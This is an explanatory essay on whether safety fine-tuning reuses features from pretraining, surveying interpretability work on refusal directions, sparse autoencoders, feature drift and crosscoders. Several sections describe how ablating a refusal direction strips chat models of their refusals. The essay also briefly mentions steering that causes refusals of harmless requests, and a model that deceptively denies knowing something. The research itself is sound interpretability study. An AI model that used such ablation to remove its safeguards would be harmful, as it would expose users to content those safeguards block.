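# Does safety and privacy fine-tuning reuse what a language model learned in pretraining?

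## What it means for fine-tuning to reuse a representation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually build one in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the network learns to continue an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Given "The capital of France is", for example, it learns to assign a high probability to "Paris". The result is a base model, which continues documents but doesn't reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning turns the base model into a chat model by training it further on a far smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Safety fine-tuning is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse or otherwise handle harmful requests. A typical example pairs a request for help building a bomb with a polite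 refusal.

Chat models also hold back for reasons of privacy, for instance when a user asks for a stranger's home address. A sensitive input is a prompt that calls for restraint on either ground. (Privacy is the less tidy of the two, since a medical fact can properly pass from patient to doctor but not from doctor to employer. Contextual integrity, the theory that privacy consists in information flowing as the norms of its context allow, starts from cases like this.)

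Before safety fine-tuning begins, pretraining has exposed the model to crime reports, chemistry textbooks, leaked letters and many examples of people declining to do things. The model may well already have internal representations of harm, secrecy and even refusal. Fine-tuning reuses these representations if it gets its results by making sensitive inputs activate them, rather than by building new ones. The distinction matters because a representation of harm learned from a vast body of text plausibly covers cases that nobody wrote into the safety data, whereas one learned from a modest set of refusals might cover little beyond them. The two might also hold up differently if the model is later trained for another purpose. Establishing either difference requires evidence from inside the model.

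### Activations, directions and features

For every token in a prompt, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, often several thousand. This list is the activation at that layer and token, and it represents a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. For example, if sentences about France and otherwise similar sentences about Japan produce activations that differ mainly by a shift along one line, that line is a direction for which country the text is about. Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal).

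A feature is a direction that stands for a recognisable concept and is active on only a few inputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge, and weaker ones occur on similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues assume that models represent concepts as directions, and that a model can hold more concepts than it has dimensions by using almost orthogonal directions.

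Nobody labels features in advance. Researchers find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one on a tiny one-layer model before Anthropic scaled the method up. The autoencoder takes an activation x, assigns each feature i a strength fᵢ(x) that is either zero or positive, and then adds up the features' directions dᵢ in those strengths:

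x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here b is a constant vector and F is the number of features in the dictionary. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its rewriting x̂, plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. An activation on the word "bridge" in a travel blog might be rewritten as a large amount of "Golden Gate Bridge", some "tourist attraction" and very little else. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rewriting accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest is error, the structure in the activations that the dictionary does not capture.

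That error matters a good deal for the question of reuse. The natural way to look for reuse is to train a dictionary on the model before fine-tuning, freeze it, and apply it to the model afterwards. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a small version of this design: a dictionary of 256 features, trained only on the starting model's activations, which then measures how far the average feature strengths have moved at each checkpoint of fine-tuning. By construction, such a dictionary can describe the fine-tuned model only in the old vocabulary. Anything new either lands in the error or gets spread across old features that happen to point roughly the same way. (Crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once, are one response to this.)

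### Probes, steering and ablation

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they carry a particular piece of information. For example, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) trained probes on the final-layer activations of 1.7-billion-parameter models to tell web text labelled safe from web text labelled unsafe. If a probe succeeds on text it wasn't trained on, the information can be read from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers.

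A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran a probe for moral content on 25 training stages of OLMo-3, a model whose developer publishes its intermediate checkpoints, and the probe scored 100% at every stage. Yet interventions on the finished chat model suggested that about three-quarters of what drives its refusals lies outside the directions for moral content. The causal result comes from that one model and 42 pairs of prompts, so the fraction may not carry over to other models, though the general warning about probes still applies to them.

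To find out what a direction does, researchers change it and watch the output. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. For its public demonstration *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic turned up the model's Golden Gate Bridge feature without further training. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Ablation means removing a direction. If r is a direction of length 1, ablation replaces x with x − (x·r)r, so an activation with 3 along r and 7 along an orthogonal direction keeps only the 7. If ablating a direction removes a behaviour, the direction played some causal part in it.

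### The refusal direction

These tools met the subject of refusal in Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Their recipe needs only two sets of prompts and a subtraction. At a chosen layer and token, one averages the activations over harmful prompts, averages them over harmless prompts, and takes the difference:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

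In each of 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a direction of this kind whose ablation prevented the model from refusing harmful instructions. Adding the direction made the models refuse even harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga. These results are strong causal evidence that the direction controls refusal in those models, but they don't establish what it represents. Arditi and colleagues noted that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". The formula gives some reason to suspect this, because it contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones and picks up any difference between them.

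Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of up to five dimensions, made of positive combinations of orthogonal directions, in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including requests with missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma-2-9B-it, but steering along any of them produced almost the same rise in refusals, on both harmful and benign prompts. When they ablated the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the prompts in several non-safety categories. Joad and colleagues also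 used a sparse autoencoder and found a core of features shared across kinds of refusal and a tail of specialised ones.

So refusal may have parts, and those parts may have different origins. Joad and colleagues could not determine whether they do, because they studied only chat models (what they call the "base model" is the chat model without steering).

To check whether the chat model's direction came from pretraining, one can compute the same difference of means in the base model and take the cosine between the two directions. Reblitz-Richardson calculated that two unrelated directions in OLMo-3's activation space have a cosine of about 0.012 by chance. A stricter comparison, which accounts for the uneven spread of real activations, puts the 95th percentile of chance cosines at 0.070. A cosine can therefore be well above chance and still be much too low for the two directions to be the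 same. Reblitz-Richardson required a cosine of 0.50 before counting a direction as carried over from pretraining, a threshold that is reasonable but set by convention.

### Recognition, refusal and the link between them

To refuse a sensitive input, a model needs at least three things: a representation of the input as sensitive, the ability to produce a refusal (including whatever internal state triggers it), and a computation that leads from the representation to the refusal. Any one of these could come from pretraining while the others do not, so whether refusal is inherited is a separate question for each.

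*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether recognising harm is separate from refusing in three chat models. It took harmless requests, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Without steering, a model should answer "No". Steering along a harmfulness direction, extracted at the last token of the user's request, pushed the answer towards "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction, extracted at the last token before the model's reply, still gave "No". If the refusal direction represented the judgement that a prompt is harmful, adding it should also have pushed the answer towards "Certainly". This is good evidence that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, but it doesn't show when they learned either.

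*Base LLMs refuse too* presents evidence that base models already have some ability to refuse, even though web text seldom features an assistant turning down a user. This suggests that refusal need not come from fine-tuning.

The link is the hardest of the three to observe. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for links between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their analysis suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". An equivalent test for refusal would be to raise or suppress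 a harm feature and check whether a refusal feature changes with it, in both the base model and the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so failing to find a link would be weak evidence that none exists.

The link between a representation and a behavior can also be uneven. In the multilingual model examined in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the middle layers detect harm in much the same way across languages, but the change that produces a refusal appears in late layers and is nearly orthogonal to the harm direction (cosines of at most 0.10). Refusal can therefore vary from one language to another even when detection is uniform.

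### A worked example

In a toy example, a model's activations have only three coordinates: a harm feature, a refusal feature, and a spare coordinate that the base model leaves at zero. A harmless prompt gives (0, 0, 0). A harmful prompt gives (5, 0.2, 0) in the base model, which represents the harm clearly but still complies. After safety fine-tuning, the model refuses. At least three different changes could have caused this.

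One is amplification. Suppose the base model already has a weak connection from harm to refusal, of strength 0.04. When the harm feature is at 5, this connection gives the refusal feature its value of 0.2 (0.04 × 5). Fine-tuning strengthens the connection to 0.8, and the refusal feature rises to 4 (0.8 × 5). This is a simple case of feature drift, a change in when and how strongly an existing feature activates.

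Fine-tuning might instead leave the refusal feature at 0.2, write a value of 4 into the spare coordinate, and train later layers to turn that value into a refusal. The chat model would then refuse using a new direction, orthogonal to the old one.

The remaining possibility is rewiring, in which the base model has both features but no connection between them. The refusal feature's initial 0.2 comes from something else in the prompt, perhaps its menacing tone. Fine-tuning adds a connection of strength 0.76, and the refusal feature again reaches 4 (0.2 + 0.76 × 5).

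| | Amplification | New direction | Rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activation on the harmful prompt | (5, 4, 0) | (5, 0.2, 4) | (5, 4, 0) |
| Base-model dictionary applied to the chat model | harm 5, refusal 4, no error | harm 5, refusal 0.2, error of 4 | harm 5, refusal 4, no error |
| Harm probe trained on the base model | finds harm before and after | finds harm before and after | finds harm before and after |
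| Steering the chat model's old refusal feature down to zero | refusal stops | refusal continues | refusal stops |

The probe gives the same result in every column. It establishes that recognition came first and is silent on the rest.

In the toy model, the new direction clearly shows up as dictionary error, which makes up 16/41, or 39%, of the activation's squared length. But real dictionaries have errors even without fine-tuning, and those of Templeton and colleagues could leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained. A smaller component along a new direction could easily be indistinguishable from this ordinary error.

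Amplification and rewiring look identical in the table because they leave the chat model in the same state. Telling them apart requires steering the harm feature in the base model from 5 up to 10. The refusal feature then rises from 0.2 to 0.4 under amplification but stays at 0.2 under rewiring. In a real model, noise could hide that difference, and a very weak link in the base model seems to differ only in degree from no link.

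Comparing refusal directions can also mislead. In the base model, the difference of means is (5, 0.2, 0). Its cosine with the chat model's difference is 0.81 under amplification and 0.78 with a new direction. These values are close because the shared harm coordinate dominates the comparison. Without that coordinate, the cosines are 1 and 0.05. A high cosine between the base and chat models may therefore reflect only inherited recognition of harm, and the result depends heavily on whether researchers measure at a token where harm dominates or at one where refusal does.

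The new-direction case also covers two possibilities. If the old harm feature drives the spare coordinate, the model still recognizes harm using what it learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning has added only the decision to refuse. If fine-tuning has also created its own detector for the prompts in the safety data, the whole route from prompt to refusal is new, and the old harm feature plays no part in it, even though its value is still 5.

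### Three views and their predictions

The reuse view is that fine-tuning mainly changes when and how strongly existing features activate. If so, refusal should extend to any unfamiliar input that activates those features, including some harmless ones. The opposing view is that fine-tuning creates new representations. Refusal should then track the safety data and become unreliable as inputs differ more from that data, no matter how clearly the base model represents the harm in them. An intermediate view is that the model learns to recognize harm in pretraining and fine-tuning builds the refusal decision on top of that. In that case, the model should answer some unfamiliar requests even though a probe can identify them as harmful.

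## The view that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate

The reuse view grew out of evidence that fine-tuning needs little data. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, and it was competitive with chat models that had gone through the full fine-tuning process. They explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that fine-tuning teaches it which of the formats it can already produce to use when talking to users. The same year, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues introduced URIAL, a method that gets assistant-like behaviour from a base model without fine-tuning by putting examples in the prompt. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), a review of later work,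 traces much of the gap between base and chat models to a small set of stylistic tokens, though it argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

All of this evidence is about behaviour. A thousand examples might be enough to build one new internal direction and attach a refusal to it, so the small dataset is only weak evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing features. The prompting result is stronger evidence because a prompt can't change a model's weights, so whatever URIAL brings out of a base model must already have been there. Still, fine-tuning might produce refusals through a different mechanism than prompting does.

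### Fine-tuning as choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic develop a more specific version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that to continue a novel or a forum argument, a base model has to represent the people in it, including what they want and how they talk. They call these simulated characters personas. Post-training (their word for everything after pretraining) refines one persona, the Assistant. On this account, a chat model that declines to help with a bomb is producing what a character like the Assistant would say.

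If this view is right, a model should represent the Assistant with much the same features it uses for characters in ordinary text, and a fair amount of evidence suggests it does. Templeton and colleagues found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that activate on text where humans show those traits. Injecting these features into the activations makes the Assistant show the same traits. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction with the Assistant and helpful human professionals near one end. Steering a chat model toward the other end makes it respond as if it were not an AI. The same axis exists in the base models, where it appears to represent Assistant-like human characters.

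They also have a theoretical argument. Almost all fine-tuning data consists of dialogues in which the Assistant behaves as some helpful and decent person might. A model that can already simulate such people can fit that data easily by reusing this ability, and training probably favours easy changes, much as evolution adapted existing forelimb bones into wings and flippers rather than growing new limbs. Refusal seems like a good candidate for this kind of reuse, because people in web text often decline to do things. But the argument is about which changes are easy, and the evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning can teach anything fundamentally new. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes and another in which small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

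Proponents of this view are unsure how complete it is. Representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, which would lead researchers to find them disproportionately often (the streetlight effect). Some features appear only in fine-tuned models, and a few of those relate to refusal. A fine-tuned model can also avoid harmful content when the Assistant isn't supposed to be speaking. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to continue a bare document that begins as instructions for making anthrax, it always changes the subject. In another test, the model had to complete a user's message about a coin flip, where heads meant that the Assistant would get a dice problem and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of this test, the base model typically gave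 the two outcomes about equal probability.

Marks and colleagues could explain these observations by supposing that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. That is possible, but it makes their account harder to test. The observations still count against the extreme version of the reuse view, which holds that a chat model remains a pure text predictor and has only updated its estimate of who is speaking.

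A model that learned all of its characters in pretraining could still need something new to choose between them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it might switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who therefore answers honestly. In the second case, fine-tuning adds a switch between two characters learned in pretraining.

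### Applying a base model's dictionary to a chat model

A more direct test is to apply a base model's dictionary to the chat model. *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) did this by replacing the chat model's middle-layer activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, running the remaining layers, and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. In Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary did almost as well as one trained on the chat model itself, though it used more features per token. Results were similar for the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differ unusually much between the base and chat versions. It also failed in every model on a small set of tokens (under 1%) with abnormally large activations. Kissane and colleagues left these tokens out of most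 of their measurements.

They took this to mean that the base and chat models' activations are often very similar. But they also asked why, if the activations are so similar, the chat model refuses when the base model doesn't.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, propose an answer. They argue that the dictionary transfers because fine-tuning keeps the old features and changes when and how strongly they activate. One can measure such drift for a single feature by freezing the dictionary and subtracting, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does for models trained by reinforcement learning:

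Δ_f = (mean activation of feature f after training) − (mean activation of feature f before training)

A positive Δ_f means that training amplified the feature, and a negative one means that training suppressed it.

Galichin and colleagues compared base and chat versions of six models: Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion. At three depths in each base model, they trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on 2 billion tokens of web text, allowing 100 features to be active on any one token. They then measured the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary failed to explain. In the base model, this share was about 5% higher on chat conversations than on web text. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added only another 2 to 3%, so most of the increase came from the change of text.

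The Qwen models showed hardly any loss at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation data in Qwen's pretraining. If they are right, the Qwen comparison is weaker evidence about what models learn from ordinary web text than it seems, because some of the features counted as "old" in those models may have come from chat transcripts.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning reuses the model's existing features in general, but much weaker evidence that refusal does. The 2 to 3% is an average over every token in a large set of conversations, most of which have nothing to do with harm. If fine-tuning had created a new refusal direction that made up 20% of an activation's squared length on one token in fifty, the average would rise by 0.4 percentage points (0.2 × 0.02), which would be easy to miss in a difference of this size.

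### The explained ratio and the intersection ratio

To show that similar activations can't be the full explanation, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On them, they calculated two ratios. The explained ratio is

ER = (squared distance from x_chat to its rewriting) / (squared distance from x_chat to x_base)

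where x_chat and x_base are the two models' activations on the same token. If the dictionary worked on the chat model only because x_chat is close to x_base, there would be no reason to expect its rewriting to land nearer to x_chat than x_base itself does. A ratio below 1 means that it does land nearer. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The intersection ratio compares which features are active:

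IR = (number of features active in both models) / (number of features active in at least one)

The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, the two share about 18 of them at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that on these tokens the chat model uses a different set of features from the same dictionary.

The explained ratio seems to rule out the idea that the dictionary transfers only because the two models are similar. But at a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7, the dictionary's remaining error is still about a third to two-thirds as large as the entire shift between the models. That leaves a lot of room for new structure, which the ratio can't separate from ordinary dictionary error.

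The intersection ratio is harder to interpret. Low overlap could mean that the dictionary represents the chat model badly. Galichin and colleagues rule this out because unexplained variance rose only slightly, but that rise was measured over all tokens, and the overlap only over those where the models diverge most. Features can also change more readily than the underlying activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), raw activations remained highly aligned after substantial fine-tuning even though individual features flipped. A new direction spread over several old features would also lower the overlap.

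### Rebuilding the refusal direction

The study's work on refusal is more informative than its averages over web text. Galichin and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute the refusal direction midway through the chat version of one model, Gemma-2-2B. They then tried to reconstruct this direction from the base model's dictionary.

They scored every feature by how much more strongly it activates on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They did this once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's, using the same dictionary both times. From each ranking they took up to 64 of the top features and found the combination of their directions, with no negative weights, that came closest to the true refusal direction.

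| Number of features | Cosine with the refusal direction, features picked in the base model | Cosine, features picked in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both selections. Most of the features that distinguish harmful requests in the chat model are therefore different from those that do so in the base model, although all of them come from a dictionary trained without the chat model.

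Galichin and colleagues then tested whether the rebuilt direction causes refusal. They ablated it at every layer and token while the chat model answered 100 harmful prompts, and a separate classifier judged whether each answer was safe. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10%, the same drop as when the true refusal direction is ablated. Adding the rebuilt direction during harmless requests made the model refuse about half of them. The direction rebuilt from the base model's selection had much weaker effects. Ablating it left about 70% of answers safe, and adding it produced refusals less than 5% of the time.

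A combination of pre-existing features controls refusal in the chat model, and most of those features weren't especially sensitive to harmful requests before fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues take this as confirmation that safety fine-tuning repurposes existing concepts.

### The unexplained three-quarters

A cosine of 0.51 means the rebuilt direction accounts for 26% of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51²). The other 74% lies outside the span of the fit and might consist of existing features left out of the fit, structure the dictionary didn't capture, or something fine-tuning created.

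The ablation result is some evidence for reuse. Ablating another direction, at a cosine of 0.51 to the true direction, made refusal collapse as thoroughly as ablating the true direction. If the chat model's refusal signal lay purely along the true direction, this would remove only about a quarter of the signal in a single step. The quarter that old features can express may be the part that later layers respond to. Alternatively, removing a quarter at every layer may be enough to stop the signal from building up, in which case the result is weak evidence about which part matters.

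The second explanation would apply to any direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the refusal direction, whatever it was made of. Galichin and colleagues don't report results for random features or for an arbitrary direction at the same angle. Without that comparison, the causal tests may show only that a direction closer to the refusal direction works better than one further away. Chance alone wouldn't produce a cosine of 0.51. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a reconstruction from 64 random directions would reach at most about 0.17 on average, although the uneven spread of real activations would raise that figure somewhat. But Galichin and colleagues chose the features in the better reconstruction because they responded, in the same model, to the same contrast that defines the refusal direction, so their better fit is unsurprising.

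If fine-tuning had created a new direction, the frozen dictionary would have spread it over old features. Those features would be active on harmful requests in the chat model and quiet in the base model. A combination of them would imperfectly reconstruct the direction, and ablating that combination would weaken refusal because the two overlap. Galichin and colleagues observed all of this, so their results fit a new direction as well as the reuse of existing features. Finding out what the 64 features respond to in ordinary web text would help distinguish these explanations. The case for reuse would be very strong if they respond to passages such as someone declining an invitation or a clerk rejecting an application. A new direction would seem more likely if they respond to a mix of unrelated things. Galichin and colleagues don't report what the features respond to.

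The comparison with features picked in the base model does do some work. It counts against pure amplification, since turning up the features that already respond to harmful requests should have left the two selections overlapping by far more than 5 in 64. Even this has a wrinkle, since a base model has no chat format. Galichin and colleagues measured the base model at a line break after the request and the chat model at the final token of its chat template, so some of the difference between the selections may come from the format. Running the base model on the chat template would have helped to separate the two. (The steering test was also somewhat uneven. A best-fitting combination at a cosine of 0.34 has 0.34 times the length of the true direction, against 0.51 times for the better one, so unless they rescaled it, the base selection got a weaker push.)

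If fine-tuning does more than amplify existing features, there is less reason to expect refusal to extend to everything the base model already represents as harmful. Features that did not respond specifically to harmful requests before fine-tuning could now activate in the new contexts that the safety data taught and in few others.

Galichin and colleagues also describe refusal as "absent in base models", which *Base LLMs refuse too* disputes. If a base model sometimes refuses, features active only during those refusals would look almost inactive when averaged over all harmful requests. Some of what looks like drift could then be an existing state that occurs more often. The refusals that the rebuilt direction induced are also limited evidence, because Joad and colleagues found that steering along geometrically different refusal directions has much the same effect. The causal tests cover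 only one model, which has 2 billion parameters.

The missing 74% may be less of a problem for the reuse view than it seems. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues trained dictionaries on the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, using either general text (mostly from the web) or chat conversations, and tested how faithfully each dictionary preserved the chat model's refusal direction. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat data preserved the direction better than one trained on the chat model with general text, so the choice of text mattered more than whether the model had been fine-tuned.

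Individual features differed in the same way. In the dictionary trained on the chat model using general text, the feature closest to the refusal direction was a broad one for references to harm, active on words like "bomb". The dictionary trained on the same model using conversations had a feature for the end of a harmful request, and ablating that single feature bypassed refusals slightly better than ablating the refusal direction itself. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in general text for a dictionary of 32,768 features to include one for them.

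Galichin and colleagues trained their dictionaries on web text, so part of the direction that they couldn't rebuild may already have been in the base model, in a form that such a dictionary was unlikely to capture. Kissane and colleagues' result comes from one very small model. Chat transcripts also contain many refusals, so the better dictionary may be better partly because the base model processed other models' refusals during dictionary training. Their result still means that a low cosine is poor evidence that a direction is new. Reuse is also hard to establish from a good average reconstruction, which is poor evidence for it.

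### Unknown people and backtracking

Two studies of other behaviours avoid some of these problems by starting with something found in the base model and then examining what it does after fine-tuning.

Chat models often decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people or films, whereas base models tend to make up an answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the origin of this behaviour in Gemma 2. They asked the base model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched dictionaries trained on the base model for features that activate on one group and not the other, across all four types. One such feature activates on two invented entities, a player named "Wilson Brown" and a Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

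Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat model with this feature. This made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. They compared the effect of steering with that of ten random features, a kind of control that the refusal study lacks. They also partly explain how the feature works. It reduces the attention that later parts of the model pay to the entity's name, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve facts about the entity.

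This is probably the clearest evidence for reuse of a specific feature, since the feature has a recognisable meaning in the base model and seems to keep it in the chat model. However, the steering was very strong, at around twice the typical length of the activations, and the effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The model also refuses because it lacks facts about the person, not to protect their privacy, and the same feature would presumably stay inactive for someone whose address the model had memorised.

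*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward et al., 2025) studies backtracking, in which a reasoning model (a chat model trained to work through a problem at length before answering) stops, writes "Wait" and tries another approach. Ward and colleagues had a reasoning model built from Llama-3.1-8B write out solutions, then fed the same text to both that model and its base model. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average activation about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

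Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction did. The direction doesn't just promote the word "Wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at all, so fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to use an existing direction to backtrack. The direction is only part of the mechanism, because it is also present in many places where no backtracking follows. Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model.

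Galichin and colleagues did not test refusal in this way, since they intervened only on the chat model. The matching experiment would add the rebuilt refusal direction to base Gemma-2-2B and count how often the model starts to refuse.

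## The view that fine-tuning creates representations of its own

The feature drift study used a dictionary trained only on the base model, so it couldn't reveal features that fine-tuning added. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both the base and chat models, and early results seemed to show features that exist only in the chat model.

Fine-tuning probably creates at least some representations of its own, because a chat model has to keep track of things that hardly matter when continuing a web page, such as whether a question is about the model itself or whether it has just refused a request.

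### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same token and gives each feature a single strength, which the two models share. In the version that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examine, the strength of feature j is

f_j = max(0, e_j,base · x_base + e_j,chat · x_chat + b_j)

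where the two e vectors and the constant b_j are learned. Two decoders then turn the shared strengths back into activations. Each decoder has its own direction for every feature:

x̂_base = c_base + f₁·d₁,base + f₂·d₂,base + …

x̂_chat = c_chat + f₁·d₁,chat + f₂·d₂,chat + …

Since the strengths are shared, any difference between the models has to show up in the directions. If both models use a concept, both of its directions need a substantial length. If only the chat model uses it, a base direction would just add error, so training should shrink that direction towards zero. The relative lengths (norms) of the two directions therefore give each feature a score:

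Δ = ½ × [ (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the larger of the two norms) + 1 ]

The score is 0.5 when the two norms are equal, 1 when the base direction's norm is zero, and 0 when the chat direction's norm is zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

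Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using both web text and chat conversations. With Anthropic's original training recipe, 53,569 features came out as shared, 1,437 as base-only and 3,176 as chat-only. If taken at face value, the chat-only features are representations that fine-tuning created. Minder and colleagues doubted that label, partly because relatively few of these features had a clear interpretation.

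### Shared features mislabelled as chat-only

The problem comes from the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. In the original recipe, the penalty for each feature is its strength times the sum of the two norms, f_j × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). This penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways.

Minder and colleagues describe a crosscoder error that they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. A short base direction would slightly reduce the base model's reconstruction error but add to the penalty. If the penalty outweighs the benefit, training shrinks the direction to zero. The concept is still in the base model's activations, in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

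The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is their word for a feature in a dictionary), in which a concept shared by both models is split into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Suppose that both models represent a concept along the same direction with a strength of 4. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 4 × (1 + 1) = 8. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire together incur the same penalty, 4 × (1 + 0) + 4 × (0 + 1) = 8. Both solutions also reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training loss does not favor the shared feature. In the original crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine above 0.9.

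To detect both errors they developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in each model. It takes the feature's contribution to the chat model, f_j·d_j,chat, and finds the multiplier β that makes this contribution fit a target as closely as possible. Doing this for both models gives a ratio:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio ν near 0 means that the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it about equally. The ratio can be computed on two targets. The first is the part of the activations that the other features leave unexplained, which reveals shrinkage. The second is the crosscoder's reconstruction, which reveals decoupling because other features will have rebuilt the concept there. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-specific if ν is below 0.2 on the first target and below 0.5 on the second. Most of the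 3,176 chat-only features did not meet these criteria.

They then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, an average of 100 per token. Without the penalty, nothing pushes short directions to zero. The rule also discourages decoupled pairs, because each pair takes up two places instead of the one that a shared feature takes up. The number of chat-only features fell from 3,176 to 134, and most of those 134 passed the latent scaling test.

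The new crosscoder is better at finding new features, despite the drop. When Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 chat-only features from the original crosscoder with the 3,176 highest-scoring features from the new one, the new set contained more chat-specific features at every cutoff they tried. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

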